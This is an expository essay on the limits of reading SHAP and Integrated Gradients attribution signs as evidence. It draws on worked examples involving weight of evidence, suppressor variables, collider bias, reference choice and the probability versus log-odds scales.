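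Consider an image of two pixels, both at full brightness 1, with a black reference and the model $f(x) = x_1 - 3x_1 x_2^4$. The output is −2, against 0 for the reference. The first pixel raises the output by 1 when it enters first and lowers it by 2 when it enters second, so its SHAP value is −0.5. Integrated Gradients instead brightens both pixels together from 0 to 1 and accumulates the effect of the first:

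$$\int_0^1 (1 - 3t^4)\,dt = 1 - \tfrac{3}{5} = +0.4$$

The second pixel gets −1.5 from SHAP and −2.4 from Integrated Gradients, so the attributions sum to −2 under both methods. A viewer who took the colours as evidence would have to conclude that the first pixel counts both against and for the class.

### A solution to a different problem

Kumar and colleagues mainly object that the game behind SHAP doesn't match what people use its solution for, and they go through several of these uses.

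One purpose of SHAP values is to explain why a model produced this output rather than another. People usually explain events by contrast with something that didn't happen, and each marginal contribution is a contrast of that kind. It compares the score with feature $i$ to the score without it, given the features in $S$. SHAP averages these contrasts over every $S$. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts much more relevant than others. They borrow the example of a beetle that grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people would cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. If long wings have payoff 1, the Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. These values add up to the payoff, but they divide credit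 among the factors instead of identifying which one made the difference.

People also use SHAP values to decide what to do. Kumar and colleagues take a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, and a person with $x = 1$. If $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the expected output is 0 and the person's SHAP value is +2. The score is already at its maximum, so a higher $x$ would lower it, even though the positive SHAP value and above-average $x$ might suggest the opposite.

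Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which Kaur and others observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the SHAP library. Many participants misunderstood what the SHAP output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

Kumar and colleagues' point about contrasts also applies to red and blue pixels, though they don't discuss them. Someone looking at a red region in a photograph probably wants to know whether the region counts towards the class in this photograph, with everything else in view. On a grid of 49 patches, that contrast has a weight of one forty-ninth in a patch's SHAP value, and the rest of the weight goes to contrasts between images that the viewer never sees.

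### From a signed sum to evidence

Recent papers still treat the parts of a complete decomposition as evidence without justifying that step. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) introduces APEX, which explains classifications of graphs such as molecules. The paper says that APEX's values rest on rigorous axioms and form "a complete signed decomposition of changes in the model output". It then calls positive values evidence, and adds that a word or atom may matter "precisely because it argues against the predicted class". The axioms and the decomposition support a claim about changes in the output, but a further argument is needed to treat those changes as evidence.

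*MorphoSHAP* (2026) does the same for images. It assigns Shapley values to shapes instead of pixels and turns the values into sentences, such as one saying that a certain shape "provides negative evidence". Such a sentence no longer indicates that the value is an average over partly masked images. According to *Feature salience* (2026), a related belief is widespread among developers and users of SHAP and similar methods, namely that features with strong attributions are informative about the task.

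In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) note that image explanations use a negative gradient to show a negative contribution, and write that to their knowledge "it has never been formally justified". They prove that in Integrated Gradients the sign of the averaged gradient can depend on how far from the image the averaging extends, so it need not match the sign of the contribution. They recommend squaring the gradients, which removes the sign. Their proof doesn't cover SHAP, which is defined without gradients, but the sign of patch 1's SHAP value also depends on which situations go into the average, and in what proportions.

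Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) argue in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* that, for attribution scores in general, an input with a lower score than another may have less information about the class, none at all, or information that contradicts it. They also question whether zero is neutral, since many methods gave irrelevant inputs scores above zero in their earlier experiments on logical formulas. The concern about zero applies less to exact SHAP values with interventional removal, which are zero for any feature the model ignores. The ambiguity of low scores applies fully, because a pixel with a SHAP value close to zero may have no effect, or large effects that cancel.

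### Reporting more than the average

A defender of SHAP can reply that any single number per feature leaves something out, and that an average is a reasonable choice. Doctors find it useful to know that a drug lowers blood pressure on average, even though it may raise it in some patients. The last-step contribution isn't obviously better. In the earlier example of three patches that each show enough of a dog, removing any one of them changes nothing, so all three last-step contributions are zero and the map would be blank. Nagarajan and colleagues similarly argue that rules that concentrate on nearly complete images can miss a feature's real support in smaller contexts.

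Their own alternative is the least core, another efficient rule. It chooses values so that no group of features has a total below the group's value on its own. If that is impossible, it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. For the two patches, the smallest possible shortfall is 0.07, and the resulting values are +0.03 and +0.42, the same as Shapley's. With more features, the two rules can differ. The least core limits the total for any group of features to the group's last-step contribution plus the shortfall, so it tends to give less credit to distractors. In the photographs, it reduced the fire's total from 3.60 to 0.85 and the flag's from 3.76 to 1.77. Both totals remained positive, so a viewer who reads signs would draw the same conclusion as before.

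The reply succeeds if "positive" means "positive on average". One remedy would then be to report the spread as well, as people normally do with averages. Patch 1's two marginal contributions have a mean of 0.03 and patch 2's have a mean of 0.42, both with a standard deviation of 0.07. A spread of that size puts the sign of patch 1 in doubt, but not that of patch 2. The confidence intervals that Merrick and Taly recommend instead measure the error from using a limited sample of references. More sampling narrows those intervals but doesn't reduce the gap between patch 1's two contributions, +0.10 and −0.04.

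Software that samples orders of entry already has the data to plot a region's contribution against the logit of the patches around it. Nagarajan and colleagues, who used 100 random orders for each image in their marker experiment, make such plots to show where a region's effect changes from positive to negative. Displaying a plot for every pixel would be hard, but software could show one when the user clicks on a region.

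Another remedy is to report interactions separately. The two-patch game then has three numbers (the dividends 0.10, 0.49 and −0.14) instead of two. A reader can see from them that patch 1 helps when it is alone and that the two patches together do worse than the sum of their separate effects. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that folding interactions into one score per input loses important information, and they use a method called SHAP-IQ to estimate interaction terms.

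Including interaction terms makes the explanation much longer. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and a full account would need a term for every coalition, which is as much information as the original game contained. Grouping the pixels into a grid of 49 superpixels reduces the number of pairs to a manageable 1,176. But the signs of interaction terms are just as easy to misread. In the example of the three dog patches, each pair has a term of −1. The term is negative because the second patch repeats evidence the first already gave, so it does not mean that either patch is evidence against a dog.

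## When a positive value is statistical evidence for the class

A ruler beside a skin lesion can be evidence of cancer in one clinic and not in another, even if the classifier gives the same scores in both. A definition of evidence therefore has to include how often an observation occurs with and without the class.

### Good's weight of evidence

The usual definition is that of the statistician I. J. Good, who in *Weight of Evidence* called the topic "almost as important as that of probability itself". The weight of evidence of an observation $e$ for a hypothesis $h$, against the alternative $\bar h$, is the log likelihood ratio:

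$$W(h:e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \bar h)}$$

It is positive when the observation is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In log-odds form, Bayes' rule shows what the weight does to a belief:

$$\log \frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(\bar h \mid e)} = \log \frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)} + W(h:e)$$

The log-odds of the hypothesis after the observation are the log-odds before it plus the weight of evidence. A positive weight therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis, whatever the prior.

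Suppose a ruler appears in 40% of photographs of malignant lesions and 10% of photographs of benign ones. The ruler's weight of evidence for malignancy is $\log 4$, or 1.39. In a clinic where staff photograph every lesion with a ruler, both percentages are 100 and the weight is $\log 1 = 0$.

The weight depends on the hypothesis as much as on the observation. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) applies Good's formula to SHAP, but the hypothesis is that a certain set of features is relevant, and the evidence is repeated runs of the explanation software. For a set of two features, the default prior probability is 1/4. If 9 out of 10 runs select that set, the odds rise from 1/3 to 9, and the weight of evidence is $\log 27$, or 3.3. When the hypothesis comes from the mean of the runs themselves, Conti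 and colleagues prove that the weight grows without limit as the runs become more alike. This weight measures how stable an explanation is. The procedure selects features by the sizes of their attributions, so a feature with strong support of this kind may be evidence for the class, against it, or neither.

### Naive Bayes

SHAP values have the closest connection to weights of evidence in a naive Bayes classifier. This type of classifier treats the features as independent of one another within each class, so the probability of a whole input given the class is the product of the probabilities of its features. With two classes and a prior probability $\pi$ for the target class, the log-odds are a sum:

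$$f(x) = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{j=1}^{d} W_j(x_j), \qquad W_j(x_j) = \log\frac{p(x_j \mid Y=1)}{p(x_j \mid Y=0)}$$

Here $Y=1$ means that the input belongs to the target class. The model is additive, so interventional removal gives each feature its own term minus that term's average over the references:

$$\phi_j = W_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[W_j(R_j)]$$

Lemaire and Clérot (2026) give this formula in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* for a version of the classifier that also multiplies each feature's term by a weight. A positive weight doesn't affect the sign.

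A SHAP value is thus the feature's weight of evidence minus the average weight of evidence. A positive value means that the feature's weight of evidence is above average. If the average is zero or above, the feature must be evidence for the class, but if the average is below zero, the feature may be evidence against the class.

Suppose 80% of the photographs in a collection show a dog, and one of the classifier's features grades how dog-like the animal's snout looks.

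| Grade | Probability among dogs | Probability among other animals | Weight of evidence for "dog" | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.70 | 0.10 | +1.95 | +1.24 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.22 | −0.48 |
| Low | 0.05 | 0.70 | −2.64 | −3.35 |

In the whole collection, 58% of the photographs have the high grade, 24% the middle grade and 18% the low grade. The average weight of evidence is $0.58 \times 1.95 + 0.24 \times 0.22 - 0.18 \times 2.64$, or +0.71.

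The middle grade is weak evidence for a dog. If the snout is the only feature, observing the middle grade raises the probability of a dog from 0.80 to 0.83. But its SHAP value is −0.48, because efficiency requires the value to equal the photograph's log-odds minus the mean log-odds of the collection, not minus the log-odds of the prior. The photograph's log-odds are 1.61, and the mean is 2.09, a probability of 0.89.

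If the software explains the class "not a dog" instead, every log-odds changes sign. The middle grade then has a weight of evidence of −0.22 and a SHAP value of +0.48. A plot would show the middle grade in red although it is evidence against "not a dog".

The zero point depends on the mix of classes among the references. The middle grade has a negative value for "dog" when dogs make up more than about 63% of the references. With a balanced reference set, its value would be +0.38.

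Comparing the same feature in two photographs cancels the average. If one snout has a SHAP value 0.5 higher than another, its weight of evidence is also 0.5 higher. Lemaire and Clérot use this to prove that the distance between two inputs is the same whether it is calculated from their SHAP values or their log-odds terms. An earlier paper, *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023), compares the two quantities on ten datasets and reports "fair agreement". This is unsurprising because the two differ by a constant for each feature, but they can still have opposite signs near zero.

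Naive Bayes is a poor model of photographs because neighbouring pixels resemble each other within every class. If a hundred pixels cover the same patch of brown fur, the classifier counts nearly the same evidence a hundred times. Each pixel's weight is correct for that pixel alone, but the sum greatly overstates the evidence in the patch.

### Evidence given everything else

A dog's left ear makes it much more likely that a photograph shows a dog, but the right ear adds little once the left one is in view. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, study this kind of overlap in credit scoring, where the target class is "will default" and positive evidence therefore counts against the applicant. They define the conditional weight of evidence of feature $j$ by holding all the other features, $x_{-j}$, at their observed values:

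$$W_j(x) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid x) - \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid x_{-j})$$

The logit function converts a probability to log-odds. By Bayes' rule, the difference in log-odds from learning $x_j$ is the log likelihood ratio of $x_j$ among records that agree on everything else. Suppose an applicant's probability of default is 10% given everything in the record except credit-card use, and learning the credit-card use raises it to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, so the credit-card use has a conditional weight of $\log 2.25$, or 0.81.

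Conditional weights don't have to add up to the weight of evidence of the whole record. If two features duplicate each other, removing either one loses no information, so each has a conditional weight of zero even when together they are strong evidence. The sum can also be too large. Suppose two features are independent coin flips and the risk of default depends only on whether they differ. Neither feature changes the odds by itself, but each has a conditional weight equal to the weight of the pair, so the sum is twice what it should be.

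To get parts that add up, Sudjianto and Burakov apply Shapley's rule to evidence. Their value function is the weight of evidence of the features in $S$ taken together:

$$V_x(S) = \operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid x_S) - \operatorname{logit} \pi$$

When a feature joins a coalition, the change in $V_x$ is the feature's weight of evidence given that coalition. The Shapley value, written $E_j$, is the average of these weights over all orders in which the features can join. In both examples, each feature gets half of the total.

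The weight of evidence of patch 1 in the two-patch image was unknown. If the classifier's four scores were the true probabilities of the class given the visible patches, patch 1 would be evidence for the class by itself (a weight of +0.41) and against it once patch 2 is known (−1.65). But a score on a partly masked image is rarely such a probability, because the classifier also responds to the fill.

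### When SHAP values and evidence coincide

Sudjianto and Burakov prove that SHAP values equal the average weights $E_j$ if three conditions hold together. The model's probabilities must be the true ones, the absent features must be removed conditionally, and the averaging must take place on the probability scale, with the conversion to log-odds afterwards. The value function is then

$$v(S) = \operatorname{logit} \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(f(X)) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

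where $f$ is the model's log-odds output and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. The proof is short. Averaging the true probability of the class over all inputs that share the values $x_S$ gives the probability of the class given $x_S$. So $v(S)$ is $\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1 \mid x_S)$, which differs from $V_x(S)$ only by the constant $\operatorname{logit} \pi$, and a constant has no effect on Shapley values.

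Averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging probabilities and then converting the mean to log-odds, because the conversion is nonlinear. In Sudjianto and Burakov's example, the inputs that share $x_S$ are equally likely to have log-odds of 0 or 4, so their mean log-odds is 2. The corresponding probabilities are 0.50 and 0.98. Their mean is 0.74, which converts to log-odds of 1.05.

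This difference alone can reverse the sign of an attribution. If the snout grade is the classifier's only feature, the classifier's probabilities are true, and interventional and conditional removal are the same, so the first two conditions hold. Averaging log-odds gave the middle grade an attribution of −0.48. Averaging probabilities puts the baseline at the prior, 0.80, and gives the middle grade an attribution of +0.22, which is its weight of evidence.

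If SHAP explains the true class probability and removes features by conditioning, then $v(S) = P(Y=1 \mid x_S)$. Each marginal contribution has the same sign as the feature's weight of evidence given the coalition $S$. However, the average of these probability differences can have a different sign from the average of the corresponding log-odds differences.

Under all three conditions, a positive SHAP value for the log-odds means that the feature is evidence for the class on average over the orders in which features are added. If adding the feature also never lowers $v$, the feature is never evidence against the class, whichever other features are known.

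Image classifiers don't meet these conditions. A network that relies on rulers gives the wrong probabilities for a clinic that always uses them. Conditional removal would require averaging over all the photographs that match the visible patches, but the usual software blurs the hidden patches or paints over them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a SHAP value may have the right sign without them, but the sign then needs another justification.

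With a single reference, there is still a simple relation for the last step. If the model's probabilities are true, replacing feature $j$ by its reference value $r_j$ changes the log-odds by

$$f(x) - f(r_j, x_{-j}) = W_j(x_j; x_{-j}) - W_j(r_j; x_{-j})$$

because the probability given $x_{-j}$ is the same in both conditional weights and cancels. Sudjianto and Burakov prove a version of this for applicants and references. For an image, the change is the evidence in the patch minus the evidence in whatever replaces it. A black square over the sky may itself be evidence for a night scene, and a fill that never occurs in real photographs has no defined weight of evidence at all.

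### Evidence in simulated credit records

With real data, nobody knows the true conditional weights, so Sudjianto and Burakov simulated five datasets of 300,000 loan applicants. Each record has six groups of fields, including delinquency, revolving credit (such as credit cards) and the age of the credit file. Because they wrote the formula for the probability of default, they could compute the true evidence numerically and compare estimates with it.

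The groups often overlapped. For applicants whom the model declined, the true conditional weights summed to 0.74–0.88 on average across the five datasets, while the total evidence averaged 1.39–1.58. The sum was clearly below the total for 75–81% of these applicants and clearly above it for 15–21%.

Because of such overlap, averaging over orders can give a feature a positive Shapley value even when all three conditions hold and the feature adds nothing to the others. Among declined applicants, instalment debt had a mean conditional weight of 0.00 but a mean $E_j$ of 0.12. In a smaller check, Sudjianto and Burakov removed instalment debt from the formula for default. Its conditional weight became exactly zero for everyone, but its mean $E_j$ fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people under financial stress tend to have more debt outstanding.

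Sudjianto and Burakov were able to estimate the conditional weights from data. Their best method was to train a second model to predict the first model's probabilities without the feature group in question, then take the difference between the two models' log-odds. For every feature group, the estimate had the correct sign for at least 96% of applicants whose true weight exceeded 0.25 in absolute value. A weight of evidence that ignores the rest of the record had the correct sign for file age in only 28% of cases. They had deliberately made the effect of file age change direction with credit-card use, so this figure shows what can go wrong, not what is typical of lending. The first model fitted the simulated data well, and they didn't test the method on a model that fitted poorly.

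They also computed Shapley values of the model's log-odds, using applicants who had narrowly passed as references. Among declined applicants, the mean Shapley value for revolving credit was 0.42, close to the mean $E_j$ of 0.43, but for delinquency the mean Shapley value was 0.85 and the mean $E_j$ was 0.62. The two measures could differ much more for individual applicants. One applicant had used 53% of a credit limit of about $30,800. This was evidence of default, with a conditional weight of +1.05 and an $E_j$ of +0.71, but the Shapley value for revolving credit was −0.07 because the references had also used 53% of their limits on average. With references whose history of delinquency was more like the applicant's, and who had used only 27% of their limits, the Shapley value was +1.14.

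Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant for an unusually large change between the two sets of references, so the case doesn't show how often signs disagree. The same record also contains a milder conflict, unrelated to the references. The age of the applicant's credit file had a true conditional weight of +0.04, which made it very slightly adverse given everything else in the record, but its true $E_j$ was −0.19, which made it favourable on average over the orders of entry.

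As with the ruler, the weights depend on the population. A lender usually learns whether applicants default only if it accepted them. When the simulation included an earlier approval policy, then for records that the current model would decline, the true weight of evidence for delinquency differed by 0.74 on average between the accepted accounts and all applicants.

### Features that help without being informative

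A classifier can also benefit from a feature that has no association with the class. For example, in a set of photographs, the brightness of one region may depend on both the class and the lighting, while the brightness of a background wall depends only on the lighting. The wall is equally bright in both classes on average, but the classifier can use it to correct the other region for the lighting. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it suppresses noise in another feature.

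The smallest model of this situation is that of Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two features are

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The second feature is only noise, so it has the same distribution in both classes and its weight of evidence by itself is always zero.

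The best possible classifier still uses it. Within each class the features have a joint normal distribution with the same spread, and only the mean of $x_1$ differs. When one takes the log of the ratio of the two densities, the squared terms cancel and leave a linear function:

$$f(x) = \frac{2}{s_1^2(1-c^2)}\left(x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2\right)$$

The subtracted term is the noise one would expect in $x_1$ after seeing $x_2$. Because $f$ is linear and $x_2$ has mean zero, interventional removal gives the suppressor its own term:

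$$\phi_2 = -\frac{2c}{s_1 s_2 (1-c^2)}\,x_2$$

This is non-zero whenever the noise terms are correlated and $x_2$ isn't exactly average. (Wilming and colleagues scale the classifier's weights to unit length, which changes the size of the values but not their signs.)

Let both standard deviations be 1 and the correlation 0.6, so that $f(x) = 3.125x_1 - 1.875x_2$. In one photograph, the first region has brightness $x_1 = 0.2$, which is weak evidence about the class, and the wall is dark, with $x_2 = -1$. The dark wall suggests that poor lighting lowered $x_1$ by about 0.6. Correcting for this gives 0.8, close to the +1 expected for the target class, and raises the probability of that class from 0.60 to 0.92.

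| Quantity, in log-odds | First region | Wall | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence by itself | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Weight of evidence given the other feature | +2.50 | +2.10 | 4.60 |
| Average weight over both orders ($E_j$) | +1.45 | +1.05 | 2.50 |
| SHAP value, interventional removal | +0.625 | +1.875 | 2.50 |
| SHAP value, conditional removal | +1.56 | +0.94 | 2.50 |

With interventional removal, the wall gets three times the attribution of the region that carries the signal, even though the wall's brightness alone does not help predict the class. Conditional removal gives the wall a smaller value, 0.94, which comes entirely from the order in which the wall enters second. When the wall enters first, it contributes nothing, because the first region's expected brightness falls along with the wall's and offsets it exactly.

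Some value functions avoid this in Wilming and colleagues' model. One is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the class that a set of features accounts for, computed by multiplying each feature's weight in the model by its correlation with the class and summing the results. The suppressor's correlation with the class is zero, so it adds nothing to any coalition. This works only if the weights for every coalition come from the same model. Training a separate model for each set of features, as the original version of the method requires, makes the suppressor's value non-zero again. $R^2$ also describes a whole dataset, so it can't assign values to the pixels of a single photograph. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, add that the zero value holds only for this example and this approximation.

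Wilming and colleagues find that some methods outside the Shapley framework give the suppressor zero because they relate each feature to the output separately and account for correlations in the data. One such method uses the expected output given a single feature. For the wall, this is its contribution when it enters first under conditional removal.

### Is a suppressor evidence?

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the target. The paper accepts that suppressors improve predictions by carrying side information, for example about the structure of the noise, but warns that people may misread an explanation that highlights them.

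*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) turns this requirement into a test called the statistical association property. A method passes if a non-zero attribution always indicates an association between the feature and the target. Both interventional and conditional SHAP fail. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and an explanation then highlights age. A doctor might conclude that the disease is more common at some ages, or might reject a sound model for relying on an irrelevant feature. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather or an object covering part of the scene could be suppressors in photographs.

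One can reply that a suppressor is evidence once the other feature is known. Knowing that a thermometer reads one degree too low is no help in deciding whether a patient has a fever until one also knows that the reading is 37.5 °C, which makes the true temperature 38.5 °C. Wilming and colleagues themselves point out that the suppressor depends on the class given $x_1$. A non-zero conditional weight of evidence means the same thing. In the example, the dark wall has a conditional weight of +2.10, and someone who can see the whole photograph might reasonably want that number.

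The reply is right about suppressors, but it doesn't justify reading the sign of a SHAP value as evidence. Suppose another photograph from the same model has $x_1 = 1$ and a slightly bright wall, $x_2 = 0.3$. The wall's SHAP value under interventional removal is −0.56, yet seeing the wall raises the log-odds of the target class from 2.00 to 2.56. If the photograph belonged to the other class, the first region could be this bright only under very strong lighting, and the wall's brightness would then be about 1.2. The observed 0.3 is much closer to the 0 expected for the target class.

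The wall's conditional weight is therefore +0.56, and its average weight over both orders is +0.28, but a SHAP plot would show it in blue, as a negative value. Conditional removal also gives a negative value, −0.15, because it averages log-odds instead of probabilities. The classifier has the true probabilities in this example, so averaging on the log-odds scale is again enough to reverse the sign.

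A viewer who sees a red wall also needs to know whether the wall is typical of the class or whether its brightness changes what we can infer from the other region. Only the second is true in Wilming and colleagues' model, and a single signed colour can't distinguish between the two.

### Causal context

Martin and Haufe propose a variant of the Shapley value that gives suppressors zero. They illustrate the problem with a patient who has eaten breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The blood glucose reading is

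$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. In this model 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no influence on who does. The average breakfast has 60 units of carbohydrate, with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10.

Suppose the glucose reading is 150 and the patient ate 100 units at breakfast. The reading alone raises the probability of diabetes from 0.150 to 0.922. The large breakfast explains much of the high reading, so taking it into account lowers the probability to 0.566. If the payoff is the true probability and features are removed conditionally, the Shapley values are +0.594 for glucose and −0.178 for breakfast. A reader might conclude from the negative value that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

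The negative value arises because diabetes and breakfast both affect the glucose reading. They are independent in the population, but among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes. Statisticians call the reading a collider because it is a common effect of both, and they call the association that appears when it is held fixed collider bias.

In Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley (for causal context), the features in a coalition take their values by intervention instead of observation. The contribution of feature $j$ to coalition $S$ is

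$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_j, \operatorname{do}(x_S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \operatorname{do}(x_S)]$$

and Shapley's usual weights combine these contributions. The notation $\operatorname{do}(x_S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ to the given values and so cuts them off from their normal causes. If a nurse simply types 150 into the patient's file, the number no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, and there is nothing for breakfast to explain. (Interventional removal is a different operation despite its name. It replaces the absent features when evaluating a model, whereas cc-Shapley intervenes on the present features in the process that generates the data.)

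Breakfast now gets zero. Glucose keeps its +0.594, the mean of 0.772 for the reading alone and 0.416 for the reading given what the patient ate, so its value still depends on the information about breakfast. Martin and Haufe prove that their method always gives zero to a feature with no open causal or statistical path to the target.

However, cc-Shapley is not efficient. In the example its values sum to 0.594, while the probability rose by only 0.416. The difference of −0.178 was a real change in what one should believe about this patient, and cc-Shapley omits it. Someone who asks what affects or indicates diabetes in general will prefer the zero, but someone who asks why this patient's probability is 0.566 and not 0.922 will need the negative number.

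In a second synthetic example, Martin and Haufe predict diabetes from blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. Ordinary Shapley values associate a high body mass index with a lower risk, because it helps to explain the other two measurements. With cc-Shapley the association is positive, as doctors would expect. In a biological dataset, cc-Shapley also brought the values for two proteins closer to each protein's individual association with the target.

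Giving each feature only its own association with the target would be a simpler way to deal with suppressors, but it misses features that are informative only in combination. Sudjianto and Burakov's two coin flips would both get zero. (Martin and Haufe's example of this, the product of two independent coin flips, doesn't quite work, since learning that one factor is 1 raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2.)

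cc-Shapley requires a diagram of which variables cause which, and two fitted models for each combination of a feature and a coalition. Martin and Haufe say the method doesn't scale in its present form, and they don't apply it to images. Each variable in a causal diagram needs a fixed meaning, but the pixel in the top left corner may show sky in one photograph and a dog's ear in the next.

Recognisable parts of an image suit this purpose better than pixels. Conti and colleagues describe work by Le and others that extracts concepts from images and computes each concept's weight of evidence for a predicted class. A positive number from such a method is evidence by definition, without using Shapley values, but evidence for what the model predicts can differ from evidence for what the photograph shows.

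## How the reference, the output scale and the target class change the sign

In the naive Bayes example, the middle snout grade changed sign when the share of dogs among the references changed. The same reversal can happen in a model with only one feature. Suppose the feature has weight 1 and value 3, so the output is 3. With a reference mean of 2, its SHAP value is $3 - 2 = +1$, and with a reference mean of 5, it is $3 - 5 = -2$. Efficiency holds in both cases because the SHAP value equals the output minus the expected output.

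With two features, changing the reference can flip the signs of the SHAP values while their sum stays the same. If $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ and both features are 3, reference means of 2 and 5 give SHAP values of +1 and −2. Swapping the means gives −2 and +1, and both pairs sum to −1.

### The question behind a reference

Merrick and Taly read a SHAP value as the answer to a contrastive question about why the output differs from the reference mean. For an output of 3, the answer is that the feature pushed the output up if the reference mean is 2, but that the same feature held it down if the mean is 5.

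They argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references. For instance, if grading software gives an assignment a B+, they would compare it with assignments that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all assignments.

In one of their case studies, a model that predicts default gave a rejected loan applicant a score of 0.28. When the reference was all applicants, whose mean score was 0.14, the attributions for credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were all 0.00. When the reference was accepted applicants, whose mean score was 0.05, the attributions were +0.02, +0.02 and +0.03. An applicant who wants to know how their application differed from successful ones needs the second set of values.

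In another case, the sign depends on the reference. A model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year gave a well-educated person a surprisingly low score of about 0.06. Merrick and Taly computed the SHAP values against each reference separately and then grouped the references that gave similar results.

| References | Mean score | SHAP value for education |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 |
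| A group of 28% | 0.31 | +0.08 |
| A group of 10% | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| A group of 2% | 0.67 | −0.47 |

The value was close to zero for the remaining 60% of the references. Positive and negative values cancelled out to give an overall value of −0.01, which makes education look as if it hardly mattered. However, these groups come from sorting the attributions, so they may not match any population anyone would want to ask about.

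### Two ways to remove a correlated feature

Even with the same data as references, interventional and conditional removal can give opposite signs when features are correlated. Sundararajan and Najmi have an example with the model $f(x, y) = 100x + y$ and three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expected output is 67.33. Working out the values for the two inputs with $x = 1$ gives:

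| Input | Output minus expected output | Value of $y$, interventional | Value of $y$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1,\ y = 1$ | 33.67 | +0.33 | −7.92 |
| $x = 1,\ y = 0$ | 32.67 | −0.67 | +16.08 |

Interventional removal gives $y$ its value minus its mean of 2/3, as in any linear model. With conditional removal, the attribution to $y$ also depends on what $y$ implies about $x$. Among all three inputs, $x$ is 1 two-thirds of the time, but among the two inputs with $y = 1$, it is 1 only half of the time. When $y$ enters first, it therefore lowers the expected output from 67.33 to 51, even though the model adds $y$ to the score. When $y$ enters second, it raises the expected output by 0.5. Its attribution is the mean of −16.33 and +0.5, which is −7.92.

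Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a reader could wrongly conclude from the conditional values that the model's output falls as $y$ rises. The negative value does correctly indicate that someone who learns $y$ should expect a lower output. Merrick and Taly's contrastive reading doesn't apply to conditional removal, because the comparison inputs change with every coalition.

Conditional removal also has a problem with photographs. If the software conditions on exact matches in the training data, and no other photograph shares any of the input's feature values, then a single visible feature identifies the input. The first feature to enter gets the entire difference between the output and the expected output, and all later features get zero. Sundararajan and Najmi show that averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same value. Their shared sign is the sign of that difference,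 so the map would be one uniform colour. Accepting near matches avoids this, but in their tests the attributions depended on how near a match had to be.

For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional removal as the default for tree models. They also recommend discussing conditional values when the correlation is meaningful, for example when two columns are functionally related. They consider a Shapley value underdetermined unless the author specifies the value function.

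### Probability, log-odds and decisions

Changing the output scale can reverse a sign even if the reference and the removal method stay fixed. The four probabilities in the two-patch game are 0.50, 0.60, 0.99 and 0.95. Their log-odds are 0, 0.405, 4.595 and 2.944, which define a new game.

| Order of entry | Change when patch 1 enters | Change when patch 2 enters | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, then patch 2 | +0.405 | +2.539 | +2.944 |
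| Patch 2, then patch 1 | −1.651 | +4.595 | +2.944 |
| Mean (the SHAP value) | −0.623 | +3.567 | +2.944 |

Switching the output from probability to log-odds changes patch 1's SHAP value from +0.03 to −0.62 and patch 2's from +0.42 to +3.57. Adding patch 1 alone raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but adding it after patch 2 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95. The rise of 0.10 is larger than the fall of 0.04, so patch 1's value is positive on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale the fall is larger, because it divides the odds by 5.2 (from 99 to 1 down to 19 to 1), while the rise multiplies them by only 1.5. Both sets of values satisfy efficiency on their own scales.

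With a single reference, a change of scale can't turn a rise into a fall, so it can reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP value only if the feature's marginal contributions include both rises and falls. Even then, the sign may not change. Suppose a feature raises the score from 0.5 to 0.9 when it enters first and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.6 when it enters second. The rise covers the whole range of the fall, so it is larger on every increasing scale, and the feature's SHAP value stays positive.

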